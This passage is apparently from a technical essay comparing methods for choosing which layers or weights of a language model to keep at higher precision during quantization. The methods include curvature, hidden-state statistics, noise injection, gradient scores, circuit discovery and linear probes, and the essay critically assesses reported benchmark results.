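Probes are among the methods that need the least compute, but hidden-state statistics also need only a single run, and they don't require labels. Single-layer rounding is the only method here that directly accounts for both the rounding error and its effect on the output.

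### Curvature, the older approach

Before large language models, the best-known way to choose bit-widths was to measure the curvature of the loss. Let e be a list of the rounding errors in one layer's weights, and let H now stand for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to those weights. In a fully trained model, the rise in loss is approximately

½ eᵀHe.

H is far too large to compute in full. A layer of BERT-base has about 7 million weights, so its H would have about 50 trillion entries. Curvature methods therefore summarise H with a single number. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2019 method HAWQ used the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. Its 2020 successor, HAWQ-V2, used the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues.

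The largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian can rank layers in opposite orders. Suppose layer A has one eigenvalue of 10 and 99 of zero, while layer B has 100 eigenvalues of 1. A's largest eigenvalue is ten times B's, but its trace is only a tenth of B's. If the rounding errors are independent with variance σ² in both layers, the expected rise in loss is ½σ² times the trace, which is ten times larger for B. The largest eigenvalue describes only the worst case, in which the whole error lies along the direction of greatest curvature.

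In the Q-BERT study, Shen and colleagues applied curvature to BERT and estimated that a name tagger's middle layers are the most sensitive. Curvature has an advantage over a probe because it describes the model's own loss. But the formula holds only for small errors, and the errors at 2 bits are too large for it.

### Three scores on the same models

*You Had One Job* (2026 revision) has the most useful comparison of low-compute scores with single-layer rounding. Its method, Task-Aware Quantization, uses sample prompts from the model's intended task to choose which layers to protect. The experimenters scored layers in three ways.

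The first score uses only the hidden states. Let pᵢ be the share of their variation that lies along the i-th principal direction. The spread of that variation is the entropy

information = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is high when the states vary in many directions. A layer's score is half its information minus half the variance of its hidden-state values, after rescaling both to be comparable across layers. The reasoning is that a layer with varied but stable states carries more information about the task.

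The second score comes from adding noise to one layer's output. If r is the typical range of the values in a hidden state, the noise is equally likely to fall anywhere between −δ/2 and δ/2, where

δ = r / 15.

This is the step size for rounding that range to 4 bits. The score is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the noise. It measures how an error affects the output, but the noise size is only a guess at the error that rounding the layer's weights would cause.

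The third score is how much the task score falls when one layer is rounded to 4 bits. Measuring this requires labelled answers. The experimenters treated it as a reference for checking the other two scores, not as a practical method.

With either of the first two scores, a quarter of the layers got 8 bits and the rest got 4. With the third, the eight most sensitive layers stayed at 16 bits, as did the first two and last two. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The size of the model with every layer at 8 bits is an estimate based on the component sizes the paper lists.

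| How the experimenters chose the layers | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Size of Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise injection | 28.03 | 35.35 | 39.11 | 42.48 | 5.95 GB |
| Hidden-state statistics | 30.76 | 33.35 | 37.99 | 41.60 | 5.95 GB |
| Single-layer rounding | 33.01 | 32.13 | 38.57 | 39.40 | 9.05 GB |
| Last quarter of the layers | 25.10 | 31.35 | 38.53 | 40.97 | 5.95 GB |
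| Every layer at 8 bits | 37.11 | 33.06 | 40.72 | 42.12 | About 8.3 GB |
| No compression | 37.50 | 33.20 | 41.06 | 42.48 | 14.19 GB |

Protecting the last quarter of the layers uses the same memory as the first two methods and requires no measurement. Noise injection beat it by an average of 2.3 points, and hidden-state statistics beat it by an average of 1.9, though the statistics did slightly worse on Qwen2-7B. Choosing layers by measurement seems to help only modestly.

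Small differences in this table mean little, because with 2,048 questions the sampling error on each score is about one point. On Qwen2.5-7B, noise injection scored 2 points more than the uncompressed model, which is more likely luck than an effect of discarding precision. The paper also reports both 33.35 and 34.62 for what appears to be the same hidden-state setting. On CodeMMLU, a test of understanding code, hidden-state statistics beat noise injection on three of the four models, so neither method is clearly better.

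Surprisingly, single-layer rounding scored lower on all four models than giving every layer 8 bits. It used more memory on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2-7B and somewhat less on the other two. It probably scored lower because the experimenters measured each layer's sensitivity on only 16 examples. On a multiple-choice exam, one changed answer out of 16 moves accuracy by 6.25 points, so many layers probably tied at a measured sensitivity of zero. The result is therefore weak evidence about how single-layer rounding would perform with a reasonable sample.

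Most of the improvement over uniform rounding may also not come from choosing the right layers. AWQ, a common 4-bit method that rescales important weights before rounding them, scored 23.54 on Qwen2.5-7B. Protecting the last quarter of the layers scored 31.35, about two-thirds of the way from AWQ to the best result. That gain came from the extra bits or from a different rounding method, because the last quarter was chosen without measuring which layers to protect. The paper doesn't compare its scores with those from protecting the first quarter or a random quarter of the layers.

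The missing first-quarter baseline matters because hidden states tend to grow with depth, so subtracting variance favours early layers, which are often sensitive to compression anyway. On MMLU-Pro, variance alone scored 35.11, better than the combination, while information alone scored 30.32, worse than protecting the last quarter of layers. On CodeMMLU, information alone did best, with 50.44 against 48.54 for variance and 47.22 for the combination. An engineer would therefore need to test the compressed model to know which term to use.

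Task-Aware Quantization trains no probes, so it isn't evidence for or against them. Its hidden-state score is the closest to a probe because neither method changes anything inside the model. A probe has the advantage of targeting a particular property, while the statistics behind the score reflect all variation, including variation unrelated to the task.

### Do different tasks need different layers?

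The main attraction of a probe map is that it is specific to one property. But if every task needs the same layers protected, the company can use one general ranking and doesn't need a probe map for names.

*You Had One Job* reports that 87.5% of layers got the same number of bits whichever of three tasks supplied the prompts. The tasks were trivia, code and MMLU-Pro, and the figure covers five models. If each task had picked a quarter of the layers at random, all three would have agreed on about 44% of layers, because

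0.25³ + 0.75³ ≈ 0.44.

The agreement is well above chance. The layers that changed were mostly near the start and end of the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, a single choice of layers based on prompts from all three tasks beat the task-specific choices by 0.9 points on MMLU-Pro, 2.4 on code and 4.5 on trivia.

Wang and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion by rounding layers one at a time. They rounded each layer of LLaMA-3-8B to 3 bits and measured the change in perplexity on Wikipedia text and in the loss on correct solutions to GSM8K math problems. They then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau,

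τ = (pairs of layers in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. The result was −0.08, so the two rankings put about 46% of layer pairs in the same order and 54% in the opposite order. Of the eight layers most important for perplexity, only two were among the eight most important for math, which is the number expected by chance. On Qwen2.5-7B, tau was 0.02. Wang and colleagues call this mismatch the "Perplexity Illusion" and argue that engineers who rely on perplexity protect the wrong layers for reasoning.

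The measurements behind the math ranking look too noisy to support such a strong claim. They used only 64 samples, and the change in loss ranged from −1.08% to +2.20% across all layers but the last. Rounding appeared to help in ten of the 32 layers on math and in 24 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Some of these improvements could be real, but having so many suggests that much of the ranking is noise.

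Noise in either ranking pushes a correlation towards zero. For ordinary correlations,

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(R₁R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, meaning how well each one correlates with a repeat of itself. If the reliability is 0.9 for perplexity and 0.1 for math, two identical sets of true sensitivities would show a correlation of only 0.3. Wang and colleagues could have estimated the reliability by ranking the layers again with 64 different problems. Their tests with different random seeds changed the calibration data used for rounding but kept the ranking fixed.

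Tau also doesn't reflect the most important agreement, which is that the last layer is by far the most sensitive on all three measures. Rounding that layer raised perplexity by 131%, the math loss by 109% and the science loss by 209%, while rounding any other layer changed none of them by more than 9%. An ordinary correlation between the perplexity and math results would be close to 1 because of the last layer alone.

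The compressed models provide a better argument for the Perplexity Illusion. Wang and colleagues chose bit-widths for LLaMA-3-8B in several ways, each averaging 3.5 bits. Their own method ranked layers by a weighted sum of the math and perplexity results.

| How they chose bit-widths | Calibration text | Average of seven tests | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math and perplexity | Wikipedia | 66.8 | 33.7 |
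| Random, average of three choices | Wikipedia | 65.4 | 30.6 |
| Perplexity alone | Wikipedia | 63.3 | 23.1 |
| Same for every layer | Wikipedia | 61.8 | 23.3 |
| Math and perplexity | Half Wikipedia, half math | 68.9 | 46.2 |
| Same for every layer | Half Wikipedia, half math | 66.9 | 39.5 |

Choosing layers by perplexity was worse than choosing them at random, especially for math. This result comes from one model and one perplexity-based choice, but it suggests that an engineer who cares about math shouldn't rank layers by perplexity alone. The math ranking seems to contain some useful information, though it beat random choice by only 1.4 points on average. Changing the calibration text improved uniform rounding by 5.1 points, so a company with limited time might gain more from choosing good calibration text than from ranking layers.

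The two papers conflict less than they seem to. The 87.5% figure measures how stable a score is across tasks. A score can be stable because it mostly reflects features of the model, such as the growth of hidden states with depth, while the layers' actual sensitivities could still vary. The bit-widths also differ, since Wang and colleagues rounded to 3 bits and *You Had One Job* used 4 and 8. The good results from mixed prompts are better evidence that tasks share sensitive layers, at least when all the tasks involve answering questions and no layer goes below 4 bits.

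### When a stable score misses what the task needs

Research on layer removal offers a clear example of a score that varies less between tasks than the damage does. Gromov and colleagues and Men and colleagues removed layers that barely changed the hidden state. A common way to measure that change is

score = 1 − cos(x, y),

where x is the hidden state entering the layer, y is the state leaving it, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them.

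Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) proved in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* that this score can fail completely. For any set of distinct inputs, there is a transformer that answers all of them correctly even though one of its layers scores arbitrarily close to zero. That layer has the lowest score in the model, but removing it makes every answer wrong.

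The proof relies on later layers amplifying a small change. Suppose a layer turns the state (100, 0) into (100, 0.1). The state's direction barely changes, so the layer's score is about 0.0000005. If the next layer multiplies the second number by 10,000 and the answer depends on it, removing the earlier layer ruins the answer. Other layers can get high scores by making large changes that the answer doesn't depend on.

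Real models show a milder version of this. Hinostroza and colleagues removed each of the 28 middle layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, one at a time, and measured the loss of accuracy on ten datasets. The strength of the correlation between that loss and the cosine score was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. Layer 16 of OLMo had a low score, yet removing it reduced the model's accuracy by 66% on average.

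They also report that 53.6% of the cosine score's rankings were substantially wrong. This is more informative than the 93.8% of cases in which the score got a layer's exact rank wrong, because many of those errors were small and random guessing among 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time.

The same layers looked unimportant on every task when judged by cosine similarity, but which layers mattered for accuracy depended heavily on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on math instructions but only about 1% on coding instructions. The hidden-state score in Task-Aware Quantization could similarly miss differences between tasks, although these results come from removing layers, which does much more damage than rounding them.

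Gromov and colleagues saw accuracy on HellaSwag fall as soon as they removed layers. But when Hinostroza and colleagues removed the layers that mattered least to measured accuracy on HellaSwag's training questions, LLaMA-3-8B kept an accuracy above 75% after losing 22% of its layers.

A linear probe could do better than cosine similarity here. In the example, it can easily detect a change of 0.1 by giving the second number a large weight, as long as the change is consistent and the penalty on large weights isn't too strong. But it would detect the change just as easily if no later layer amplified it, so a probe can find small, informative changes without showing which ones the answer depends on.

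### Choosing individual weights with gradients

Gradients give a much finer ranking because they estimate the importance of every weight separately. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, kept about 0.35% of a model's weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 2 or 3 bits. If w is a weight, Q(w) its rounded value and L the loss on examples of the task, then

score = |w| · |∂L/∂w| · |Q(w) − w|.

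The last two factors estimate how much rounding the weight changes the loss. For example, if the gradient is 0.2 and rounding moves the weight by 0.1, the loss changes by about 0.02. The first factor, |w|, gives more importance to large weights. Xiao and colleagues added it because a weight near one of the rounding levels would otherwise get a score near zero, however important it is. But multiplying by |w| still leaves the score near zero. This may not be a problem, because rounding barely moves such a weight.

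One study compared seven scores for choosing which weights to protect in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It kept everything else the same, including the number of protected weights, so the comparison is cleaner than the one in *You Had One Job*. The uncompressed model got 66.5% on MMLU.

| Score for each weight | MMLU at 2 bits | MMLU at 3 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the weight | 33.0 | 59.8 |
| Gradient, keeping its sign | 34.2 | 61.7 |
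| Squared gradient | 41.8 | 62.2 |
| Size of the gradient | 42.7 | 62.1 |
| Size of the gradient × rounding error | 47.8 | 63.2 |
| Size of the gradient × size of the weight | 47.9 | 63.3 |
| All three factors | 49.2 | 63.9 |

Signed gradients did badly at 2 bits because positive and negative values from different examples cancel, as expected in a fully trained model. Including the rounding error improved results by about 5 points at 2 bits but only about 1 point at 3 bits. The choice of what to protect matters most when the remaining weights have very few bits.

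At 2 bits, the full method also did well against other methods, scoring 36.1% on GSM8K compared with 20.1% for SliM-LLM, which gives some groups of weights one bit more than the average and others one bit less. At 3 bits, the scores were 67.1% and 66.2%, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

These results are also evidence that the task can matter a great deal. Xiao and colleagues compressed the model to 2 bits and tested it on the humanities part of MMLU. It scored 48.0% when the calibration examples came from the humanities, 37.6% when they came from science subjects and 31.2% when they came from Wikipedia. The examples affected both the choice of weights and the rounding, so these scores don't show how much each contributed. At 3 bits, the humanities and science examples led to nearly equal scores of 60.2% and 59.9%.

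A probe map can't rank individual weights. The smallest unit it can protect is usually a layer, which in this model contains about 3% of the weights in all the layers, nine times as many as Xiao and colleagues kept at 16 bits. If the sensitive weights are scattered across many layers, protecting whole layers wastes most of the extra bits. However, collecting the gradients takes more computing power than making a probe map. For Qwen2.5-7B, it took 2.8 hours and up to 93 GB of graphics memory, although Xiao and colleagues say better engineering could reduce the memory.

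### Choosing components with circuits

Circuit discovery tries to find the parts of a model that cause a particular behaviour, which seems to be the information a probe map lacks. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library with 13 circuit discovery methods. Most compare the model's internal states on two contrasting inputs and use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the difference in the output. The library can then keep the most important components at high precision, and users can compare that choice with uniform rounding and with protecting random components at the same budget.

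Seth and colleagues rounded two models to 3-bit weights and 8-bit hidden states, keeping 5% at full precision. They report that circuit-guided choices of what to keep did not do significantly worse than uniform rounding. This is a weak result, since the reason for finding a circuit is to do better.

Seth and colleagues also asked whether a more accurate circuit is a better guide to compression. One test of accuracy runs the circuit normally but replaces internal states elsewhere in the model with those from a contrasting input. Across nine methods of choosing components, scores on this test correlated only weakly (0.23) with accuracy after rounding. The correlation was 0.73 for a stricter test, which sets everything outside the circuit to zero. They suggest that zeroing a component is closer to the effect of rounding error than replacing its states is. With only nine data points and several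 correlations to choose from, this is only an interesting hint.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned only the 30% of a model's weights that a circuit marked as important, and compared this with fine-tuning a random 30%. Accuracy was about the same, with an average difference of −0.001 over 16 combinations of method and model. When they removed 30% of Llama-3.2-3B instead, the choice mattered a lot. The best circuit method kept 98.6% of the original accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions, the worst kept 50.2%, and random removal kept 51.9%. A ranking that works for removing components, including one from a probe map, may therefore be useless for choosing their bit-widths.

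### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies compared layer rankings from trained probes with rankings from another score at the same budget. The July 2026 experiment compared its probe map only with uniform, random and reversed plans, and LPASS compared its probe-chosen depth with shorter models and random removal. There is therefore no good evidence that probe maps are better or worse than noise injection, gradients or single-layer rounding for choosing which layers to protect.

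An experimenter could settle the question for one model, the company's name tagger, by testing every option. There are only 495 ways to give 8 bits to four of BERT-base's twelve layers and 2 bits to the other eight. The experimenter could round the fine-tuned tagger each way, score its labels, and rank the results to see where each method's choice falls. A random choice would come about 248th on average. If the probe's choice came 10th and the first four layers came 150th, the probe would have provided useful information beyond layer position.

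The experimenter would have to decide in advance how to turn the map into a choice of layers. The four layers with the highest probe accuracy may not be the four where accuracy rises most, and picking whichever did better afterwards would give the probe an unfair advantage. The experimenter should also repeat the test with other properties and with 3-bit or 4-bit rounding, since at 2 bits most of the 495 plans might ruin the tagger and leave little to compare.

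### When a probe is worth running

A probe isn't worth the trouble for choosing bit-widths in a small model. Rounding BERT-base one layer at a time and scoring the tagger each time is nearly as quick, and it directly measures the performance the company cares about. The company can score the tagger on the same labelled text it would need to train a probe.

Testing each layer directly should still be practical for larger models. Wang and colleagues rounded each of LLaMA-3-8B's 32 layers to three bit-widths and tested every version on three measures, which took about 43 minutes on one graphics processor. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, the same procedure would take about 16 processor-hours if the time for each test grew in proportion to the model's size. That is a significant amount of computing time, but a company needs to run the procedure only once for each model and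 rounding method.

A probe could still reduce the number of test runs by narrowing the search, though perhaps not by much. In the August 2026 tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the probe for sycophancy peaked at layer 21, while rounding parts of layers 14, 18 and 19 caused the specific damage. Testing only the layers up to the peak would have found all three but saved just seven of 28 runs. Testing only the three layers nearest the peak would have missed them all. Noise injection and gradients can also narrow the search, and both measure an effect on the output.

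There is little to gain from ranking a model's layers if 8-bit compression makes it small enough and barely lowers its accuracy. Xiao and colleagues compressed Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 8 bits with GPTQ, a standard method that adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each rounding error. The model scored about 72.5% on GSM8K, compared with 73.5% before compression.

A probe is most useful when the company hasn't yet decided which layer the model's answer will come from. The probe can show where to attach a classifier, and the company can then delete the later layers.

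Probes can also help explain damage that another method has found. Suppose rounding only layer 7 lowers the tagger's score by 6 points, but the engineer doesn't know why. The engineer could train probes for names, parts of speech and sentence structure on both the original and the rounded model. If only sentence structure became harder to read after rounding, the engineer could check sentences like the one about Toronto, where the grammar determines whether a name is a city or a team. The engineer could then restore the directions for sentence structure and see whether the labels recover.
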